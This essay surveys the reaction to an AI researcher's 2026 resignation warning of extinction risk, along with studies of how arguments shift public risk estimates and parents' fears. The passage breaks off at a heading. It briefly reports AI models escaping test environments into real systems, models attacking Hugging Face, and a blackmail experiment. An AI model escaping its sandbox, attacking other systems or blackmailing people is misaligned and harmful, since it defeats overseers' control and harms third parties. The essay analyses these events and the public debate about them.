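On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff did, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

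Within a day, two of his colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

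Coxon and Marks were mostly describing what people in the industry believe, which insiders are well placed to report. Hubinger also gave a probability, which is a different kind of claim. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was his personal estimate, not a company forecast. It would still be an opinion rather than a measurement if ten more colleagues shared it.

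Support also came from outside Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

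### Why this warning spread

By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so fewer than 150 million people saw Coxon's, and many of them may have disagreed with it or scrolled past.

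Coxon himself explained it as "basically a question of timing", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Listeners in September could therefore connect the warning with something that had already happened.

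Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. People already angry with the industry about electricity bills had a reason to share bad news about it. Hubinger's reply probably helped too, because it made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. It probably also helped that Coxon had planned ahead, giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted and starting interviews the same day. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, says that people were finally scared enough to believe the message, but does not explain why.

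Sharma resigned before the summer's escapes and just as opinion on data centres was turning, so comparing his post with Coxon's can't show which change mattered more. Focus groups from that summer offer a better clue. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how a research firm played messages about AI risk to groups of liberals and conservatives, who recorded their reactions as they listened. In July the firm told them they should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced this appeal with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and both groups then found catastrophic risks plausible.

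The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the attack may not account for the whole effect. Most participants had never heard of the attack before. If ordinary Americans didn't know about it in mid-August, it can't have prepared many of them for Coxon's post three weeks later, unless they learned of it in between. The attack may have mattered more to the journalists, politicians and heavy users of X who passed the post on.

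Chance could also explain a good deal. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others. A small early advantage, such as one famous account sharing a post, can start a cascade. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the huge audience is not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

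### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. According to Nolan, when Coxon posted, those shares could have begun trading within about five weeks, and investors might have valued the company at nearly $2 trillion. OpenAI was planning to sell shares too. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within the same fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for share offerings.

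The simplest accusation is that the warnings are lies. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a more careful one. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) accepts that the risks can be real and argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. Customers and investors have to believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful.

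The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that relies on exaggerated claims about a technology and spreads them. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger, though he doesn't doubt their good faith. He argues that fear of AI also gives the companies a reason to exist, through the idea that conscientious people must build the technology before careless ones do.

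Investors' reactions give this charge some support. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked an analyst at the ratings agency S&P whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and the analyst said no. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger could help sales, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said a company promoting a share offering wants such attention. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers feared the talk could prompt the White House to take a stake in the company.

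Peck's interviews show that a warning can be good for business, but not that anyone gave one for that reason. Coxon had less to gain than most. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if fear raised the value of the whole industry, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to raise it. His sacrifice is not evidence about the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic.

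A listener can decide how much a warning should count, without settling anyone's motives, by comparing how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were serious with how likely if it were not. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that the danger is serious. A company that profits from fear might issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 60% of the time if it isn't. That warning should raise the listener's belief only to about 14%. Now suppose a researcher has something to lose by giving the warning, and so would give it 30% of the time if the danger is serious and 5% if it isn't. That warning should raise the same listener's belief from 10% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Coxon's lost shares matter and why Serazio's argument would weaken a company's warning even if it were sincere.

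The claim that these warnings are marketing also fits poorly with the history. Bostrom was writing about extinction in 2002, long before any AI company had a product to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and many of the academics who give extinction a 5% or 10% chance in surveys have nothing to sell. And a desire for customers doesn't explain why companies ask governments to slow them down. Critics answer that the leading companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals more, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. That is possible, but it is a different claim from the marketing one, and supporting it would require evidence about which rules the companies ask for.

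In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) instead complains that technology leaders have announced one imminent danger after another, that the dangers haven't arrived, and that the public has grown suspicious. This is a reasonable account of why people lose trust, but a poor test of whether the warnings are true. If Hubinger is right that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in ten years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through any three years without one is about 97%, so both he and his critics should expect three years to pass safely.

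### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

The computer scientist Cal Newport took the warnings literally and was furious. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that employees of an American company had publicly said they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, and that they probably couldn't prevent it from going off by accident. He doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent, but his accusation doesn't depend on that, because it is wrong to take what you believe is a 10% chance of killing everyone even if the true chance is zero.

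Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes the same point by comparing AI to aircraft. If Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company didn't know how to fix it, nobody would accept "we are trying our best" as an answer.

The usual answer is that one company stopping on its own wouldn't help. Marks said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Next Web calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, since whoever stops leaves the lead to the company that worries least. This answer depends on facts about the race that nobody has established. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of extinction, and a careful one would do it with a 10% risk. If the careful company joins the race and has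 an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies less careful, raising their risks to 30% and 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

Coxon's complaint was largely about that second possibility. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Every company can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, but this can't be true of all of them.

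Newport proposes a solution that he thinks would require almost no sacrifice from the companies. He argues that the frightening incidents of the summer involved one narrow kind of system, AI agents that ran for days at a time with hacking tools, few restrictions and no supervision. Ordinary coding agents are different, he says, and the companies could stop developing the dangerous kind today. This might well prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. But Newport is guessing when he says that this is what Hubinger had in mind. Hubinger wrote about having no plan for superintelligence, and a ban on unsupervised hacking agents would not provide one.

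Newport also goes too far when he says the employees declared they had no interest in stopping. Marks explained why companies don't stop, which doesn't mean he approves, and within days Amodei called for a joint slowdown. If the race argument is true, a joint slowdown is the natural remedy, so a company's willingness to accept binding limits on itself is a better test of its sincerity than its statements about extinction.

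The marketing charge and Newport's charge can't both be fully true of the same person, though a critic can hold that each is true of some people in the industry. Executives who don't believe their own warnings may be dishonest, but they aren't knowingly gambling with anyone's life, and if they do believe the warnings, then the warnings are more than advertising.

### What are people supposed to do?

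Forlini (2026) writes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that a friend, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini couldn't find an answer in Coxon's post, which named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. Coxon mainly urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". Research on health campaigns warns against raising alarm without offering a clear response.

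Critics also objected to the lack of evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that the public didn't already know.

Krietzberg is right, but Coxon hadn't claimed to be exposing misconduct. His main factual claim was about what his colleagues believed. The best evidence for that is what the colleagues themselves say, and two of them confirmed it under their own names. The companies' own announcements in the summer had also already given the public concrete evidence that AI systems sometimes escape their developers' control. Neither kind of evidence shows that such systems will become able to kill everyone, which a leaked email couldn't show either.

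The complaint about advice is harder to answer. Politicians responded quickly, but with general statements or proposals they already had. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, by the next afternoon Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Ted Cruz, who usually champions beating China in the AI race, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that the country needed guardrails. In the July focus groups, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Coxon could easily have endorsed one of these policies, which would have given Forlini's friend something to ask her representative for.

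Forlini still thinks the post did some good. She suggests that Coxon, by speaking without documents, may have made it easier for other employees to say they are uneasy without having to prove a case.

### Sincere but not trusted

In Politico's September poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, The Express Tribune reports. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the doubters a "loud minority" and says the public is largely "buying" what AI leaders say. This overstates the result, since about a quarter of Americans chose neither answer, and anyone who agrees with Serazio that a warning can be both sincere and promotional would have found it hard to choose.

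People can also believe that someone is sincere without trusting them. In a Quinnipiac University poll released two weeks later, 74% of Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies "not so much" (29%) or not at all (45%). Only 3% trusted them a lot. If the two polls reached similar people, at least 24% of Americans think that AI leaders mean their warnings but don't trust them, because the 50% who think the warnings are sincere and the 74% with little or no trust add up to 124%.

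People can consistently distrust AI leaders and fear AI, and the distrust may even add to the fear. Newport's argument shows how sincerity can reduce trust. A chief executive who honestly expects a one-in-ten chance of disaster and carries on is more alarming than the familiar kind who exaggerates to sell shares. Neither pollster asked about employees who resign or academics like Hinton, and people might trust both groups more than chief executives.

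### What people say in private

Coxon made another claim that attracted less attention. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, the public has been hearing a milder version of what the experts think.

Some evidence supports the idea that insiders hide their worries. Marks also said that concern rises with seniority, and Axios' reporters wrote that the dozens of insiders they had talked to over several months sounded "increasingly spooked". But these accounts are secondhand, and some insiders have voiced their worries publicly. In an interview with Time, quoted by Gizmodo, Coxon objected to the word "doomer" because anyone can read what the chief executives themselves have said in public. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really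 badly". In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

Both things could be true if executives state the risk openly to some audiences and play it down to others. Researchers could test this by comparing what named people say in interviews with what the same group says in an anonymous survey. They could also compare those statements with what companies say when they offer shares, since each company has to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus.

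Researchers who warn about AI can lose people's trust whether they speak bluntly or cautiously. Hubinger was blunt, and many people read his post as either a public relations blunder or a calculated attempt to frighten them. If he had written that advanced AI "poses serious challenges that merit further research", he would have sounded unconcerned, and readers who later learned about his 10% estimate could have accused him of hiding it. Axios observes that almost every version of the industry's message sounds suspicious. People who hear that today's AI will transform their lives don't see why, given their own experience, and when they hear that future AI could be far more powerful, they ask why anyone is racing to build it.

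Researchers and the public use probabilities differently, which is part of the difficulty. Inside an AI company, "10%" can mean that the speaker is very unsure about something unprecedented, but elsewhere it sounds like a measurement. A speaker can reduce the misunderstanding by explaining the basis for the number and the conditions it depends on. Christiano does some of this by saying what could happen *if* people build superintelligence without better alignment, which tells listeners what would have to change. His statement is just as frightening as Hubinger's, but harder to mistake for a forecast of something nobody can affect.

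Doubters also have a responsibility to judge warnings fairly. If they take calm statements as proof that researchers aren't worried and alarmed ones as proof that they are selling something, nothing a researcher says could count as evidence of danger. The sacrifices researchers make and events that outsiders can check are more informative than statements. The conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by three famous executives, but their reaction changed when they heard about Hugging Face.

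### "Doomers" and a "hoax"

A label lets people dismiss a warning without discussing it. The usual label for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity is *doomer*, and Gizmodo called Coxon a "doomlord". Coxon called the term "kind of insane" and told Axios that even the word "doom" was "kind of silly", given that serious industry leaders say the same thing on the record. The label also hides large differences between people who put the risk at 10% and want companies to slow down and people who think disaster is almost certain and want a worldwide ban.

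President Trump went further on 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, when he wrote on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster". He used "hoax" to mean the claims that AI would take over and destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared them to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail. A week later, he still insisted that robots would not attack people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

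"Hoax" is a stronger accusation than "doomer" because it implies that someone is knowingly spreading a false story, rather than making an honest mistake. Trump offered no evidence of that. He also picked the version of the story that is easiest to ridicule, the one with robots. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger had mentioned robots, and the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on them.

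Trump linked the subject to climate change, which invited his supporters to treat it as another dispute between the parties. It hadn't become one yet. Cruz, a Republican, had called for guardrails days earlier, and most Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk. That poll began the day before the "hoax" post.

On 29 September Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, and held a press briefing with them outside the White House, according to a photo caption in Serazio's article. Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month, so Trump was at least willing to meet someone who took the danger seriously, though the meeting doesn't show that he had changed his own mind about it.

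## Does hearing the argument change people's minds?

A talk, a video or a few pages of text can make people more worried about AI, at least for the next hour. In three studies that asked people for a probability of catastrophe before and after, the average answer rose by one to seven percentage points. There is much less evidence on whether the change lasts or leads anyone to act.

### An evening at Harvard

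On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public book talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

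Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

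The median makes the change look larger than it was. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so the median could only stay put or jump by 20 points. In fact 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
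| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All of these groups had started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections Kestin raised. But only two of these self-described experts changed their estimates. A simpler explanation is that an hour's talk contains little new to someone who already knows the arguments, which fits the eight experts who didn't change their estimates at all. The AI experts in Field's survey also hardly changed their opinions after reading a short passage.

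The order of the questions may explain part of the pattern. Kestin and Soares didn't ask people how much they had known beforehand until the second survey. People who had just been impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known very little before it.

The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. The added confidence could equally be the effect of an hour with one persuasive speaker.

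### How much of the change came from the argument?

The people who came to this event were already unusually worried. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The results show how people interested enough to attend an evening talk react, and people who would never attend one might react quite differently.

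Kestin and Soares could not match a second survey to 40 of the 129 people who completed the first. If those 40 people's opinions did not change, the average rise among all 129 was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The study had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. Chance would move about as many people down as up, so it can't explain why 29 went up and only 6 went down. Some people may have gone up to please Soares, because after an hour with him everyone knew which answer he would prefer, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also an author of the study, and he leads an organisation that campaigns on this issue. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, though it isn't evidence that he influenced the analysis.

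Respondents in both surveys were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Since the assumption was the same each time, it can't by itself have caused the rise. But it does mean that the overall risk estimate of someone who answered 70% may be much lower. Suppose they think the risk is 70% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and they see a 75% chance that governments will. Their overall estimate is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10%, or 25%. The Harvard figures are therefore not comparable with the 5% median from AI researchers, whose question included no such assumption.

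### News stories, videos and an argument about music

Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that criticised RAND's report, has tested shorter messages on people who had not sought them out. Its *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch adults who read a news article or watched a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

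The group also asked people to rank the events that might cause human extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40% either moved AI up their list or added it. This figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers counted upward moves but did not subtract downward ones. If people's rankings vary a little each time, some will put AI higher whatever they read or watch.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes an experiment by AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers. Its staff asked about 500 Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, showed each of them one of eleven short arguments, and then asked again. The researchers introduced one of the eleven, a dummy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

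Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked ninth at raising their estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments. Across the survey, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The genuine arguments raised the average by only about 1.3 points.

AI Impacts calls this a "small and scrappy poll", and with about 45 people per argument, the exact ranking means little. But the experiment is a reason to be cautious about any study without a control group, because many people will call an argument convincing, and change their answer, even when it has nothing to do with the question.

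In a smaller first round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The counterarguments were not especially strong. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which sets out the arguments used in the test, includes the argument that competition can lead to results nobody wants and that AI will intensify competition. The counterargument is only that AI's effect on such competition is unclear.

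Kestin also raised objections at Harvard, but estimates still rose. One difference is that Soares was there to answer him, while the AI Impacts poll ended with the objections. A commenter on the poll suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help show whether people respond to the reasoning or to whatever they read last.

### Eight pages of warnings

A longer text can change some opinions about AI without clearly changing others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly examined whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles in two versions, with and without such language, and found little or no difference in the opinions readers formed.

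Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment. None had a background in computer science, and all had passed a test on the material.

After the reading, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if the reading had changed opinions than if it hadn't, which is very strong evidence of a change. They were also less confident that safety testing works. The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed their views about people losing control of AI, even though that was a large part of what they had read.

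A change in the questions may explain this result. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues worded the questions about loss of control differently the second time. Before the reading, one statement was that people may become too reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterward, one was that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI, which is much harder to agree with. Average agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points among those who read neutral articles. The warnings may therefore have increased fears of losing control after all, although the researchers didn't test this comparison.

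The questions about safety testing also changed, so that result is less reliable too. The finding about AI's effect on society is the most reliable of the three because the researchers asked exactly the same question twice.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object to warnings about extinction partly because the warnings might persuade people to focus on it. Newspapers, parliaments and research funders have limited space, time and money. AI already contributes to biased decisions, faked pornography, disinformation and lost jobs, while extinction may never happen. These critics argue that every hearing about extinction delays help for people whom AI is harming now, many of whom have little political influence. They add that technology companies benefit from the delay because they would rather discuss the dangers of future products than answer for the harm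 their current ones cause.

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe but thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated. It warned that such fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

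In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

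The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

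One result suggested that reading about extinction might distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop, and people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

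This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But people can give every worry a high rating, just as YouGov's respondents could be concerned about nine causes of extinction. The objection is mostly about limited resources, such as front pages, parliamentary time and research grants. Showing volunteers five headlines doesn't test whether extinction coverage displaces other stories in the news or other bills in committee.

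Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Some people who fear extinction have gone further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that readers are distracted, but they didn't test whether institutions are.

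### Jobs, children or extinction?

A more practical reason for campaigners to avoid the subject of extinction is that other messages may motivate more people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI in an online survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

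Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and only fourth of the six even among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them higher than most groups did. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants, so warnings about people misusing AI may persuade more people than warnings about extinction.

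This method can only rank messages against each other. The ranking could have been the same whether all 18 would have persuaded half the participants to sign a petition or none would have persuaded anyone. Coming last therefore doesn't prove that a message about extinction fails to persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average. This happened to mental health, because of a message in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

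Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people care a lot about jobs but rarely see AI's threat to them as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the message people choose as most motivating may not be the one that gets them to contact a politician.

The researchers suggest that the extinction argument did badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

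The organisations behind the test take the danger of extinction seriously. This makes their result more believable, because people trying to warn about extinction would have hoped for a different one. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to laws, such as compulsory safety testing and independent audits, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But supporters who joined to protect jobs might feel misled if they learned that the organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

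Researchers have tested messengers less thoroughly. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument that experts are worried did worst of the eleven at raising estimates, although campaigners rely on it heavily. One commenter offered a good explanation. The argument said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but the participants' own median estimate was already 11%, so trusting the experts would have been a reason to lower it.

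Comparing real news items doesn't isolate the messenger's effect either. Commenters on the Existential Risk Observatory's results thought a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking had done especially well. One credited Hawking's reputation, while another credited the smooth delivery of a different speaker in the same clip.

The evidence about pictures is better. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in which some Americans saw images of menacing AIs from films, while others saw virtual assistants, personal robots or no image at all. The images made no difference to opinions on developing, funding or banning AI, but the text did. People who read about AI as a source of social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. This suggests that a picture of the Terminator affects views on policy less than many researchers fear, though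 the experiment didn't test whether it makes extinction seem more or less likely.

### After the first hour

The table compares the main experiments. The last column lists the outside funders for Hou and colleagues and, for the other experiments, the people or organisations that did the work.

| Study | What people saw | Comparison | Main result | Who paid for or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | An hour's talk and discussion (89 people) | None | Mean probability up 6.4 points | The speaker and the moderator |
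| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video (500) | None | Mean probability up 6.8 points | The campaign group itself |
| AI Impacts | One short argument (about 500) | An argument about music | Mean probability up 1.3 points | AI Impacts |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages of warnings (97) | Before and after only | More negative view of AI's effect on society | US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government programme |
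| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines (10,800 in all groups) | No headlines | AI's ability to cause catastrophe up 0.25–0.28 on a five-point scale | Political scientists at the University of Zurich |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 competing messages (1,063) | The other messages | Jobs first, existential risk last | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and Centre for Future Generations |

None of these experiments measured whether opinions were still different weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect lasted. If the same is true here, its articles and videos would have a lasting effect of about 3.4 points.

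The evidence on behaviour is no better. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a chance to support or sign a petition, but their main article doesn't report how many did. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, but didn't check whether anyone did. None of the six experiments tested whether people respond better to one request, such as writing to a politician, than to another.

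Surveys taken after real news events give a rough idea of how far such messages reach. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 Americans. It estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. But people were hardly more worried about AI in their daily lives than in April. The share who were not worried at all had fallen from 27% to 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. A few days is a short time for news to spread, and people can agree that something should be a global priority without worrying about it themselves.

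Awareness may build up slowly, as people hear the same warning many times. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 24% included AI in their answers in the latest survey. Someone who lists AI third may still think it very unlikely to cause extinction. The question has an advantage over the experiments because it measures what people remember without a speaker or a headline in front of them. But the survey had only 300 participants, so even with a random sample the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower.

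## What should children be told?

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report from late September 2026, describes parents who had come across the extinction warnings. Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, DC, read them on her phone while walking home from her children's school. She knew the subject well, having left a research job to start an organisation that studies AI's effects on work. She stopped a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said.

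*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish version of the story, also describes Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia. Black thought for a long time about climate change before deciding to have a child. When her son was born three and a half years ago, she hadn't thought about superintelligent computers, but now she thinks about them constantly. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to tell her representatives she wanted AI development to stop. Kinder wants mothers to organise and suggests a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk.

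These parents were dealing with their own fear, and Black's son and Kinder's youngest were too young to have read the news. Older children may raise the subject themselves. ParentMap's *My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I* (2026) answers a letter from a parent near Seattle whose 12-year-old daughter worried a lot about climate change, AI and the future. The parent shared these worries and didn't want to tell her that everything was fine, but didn't want to "follow her into the dark" either.

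### What young people fear about AI

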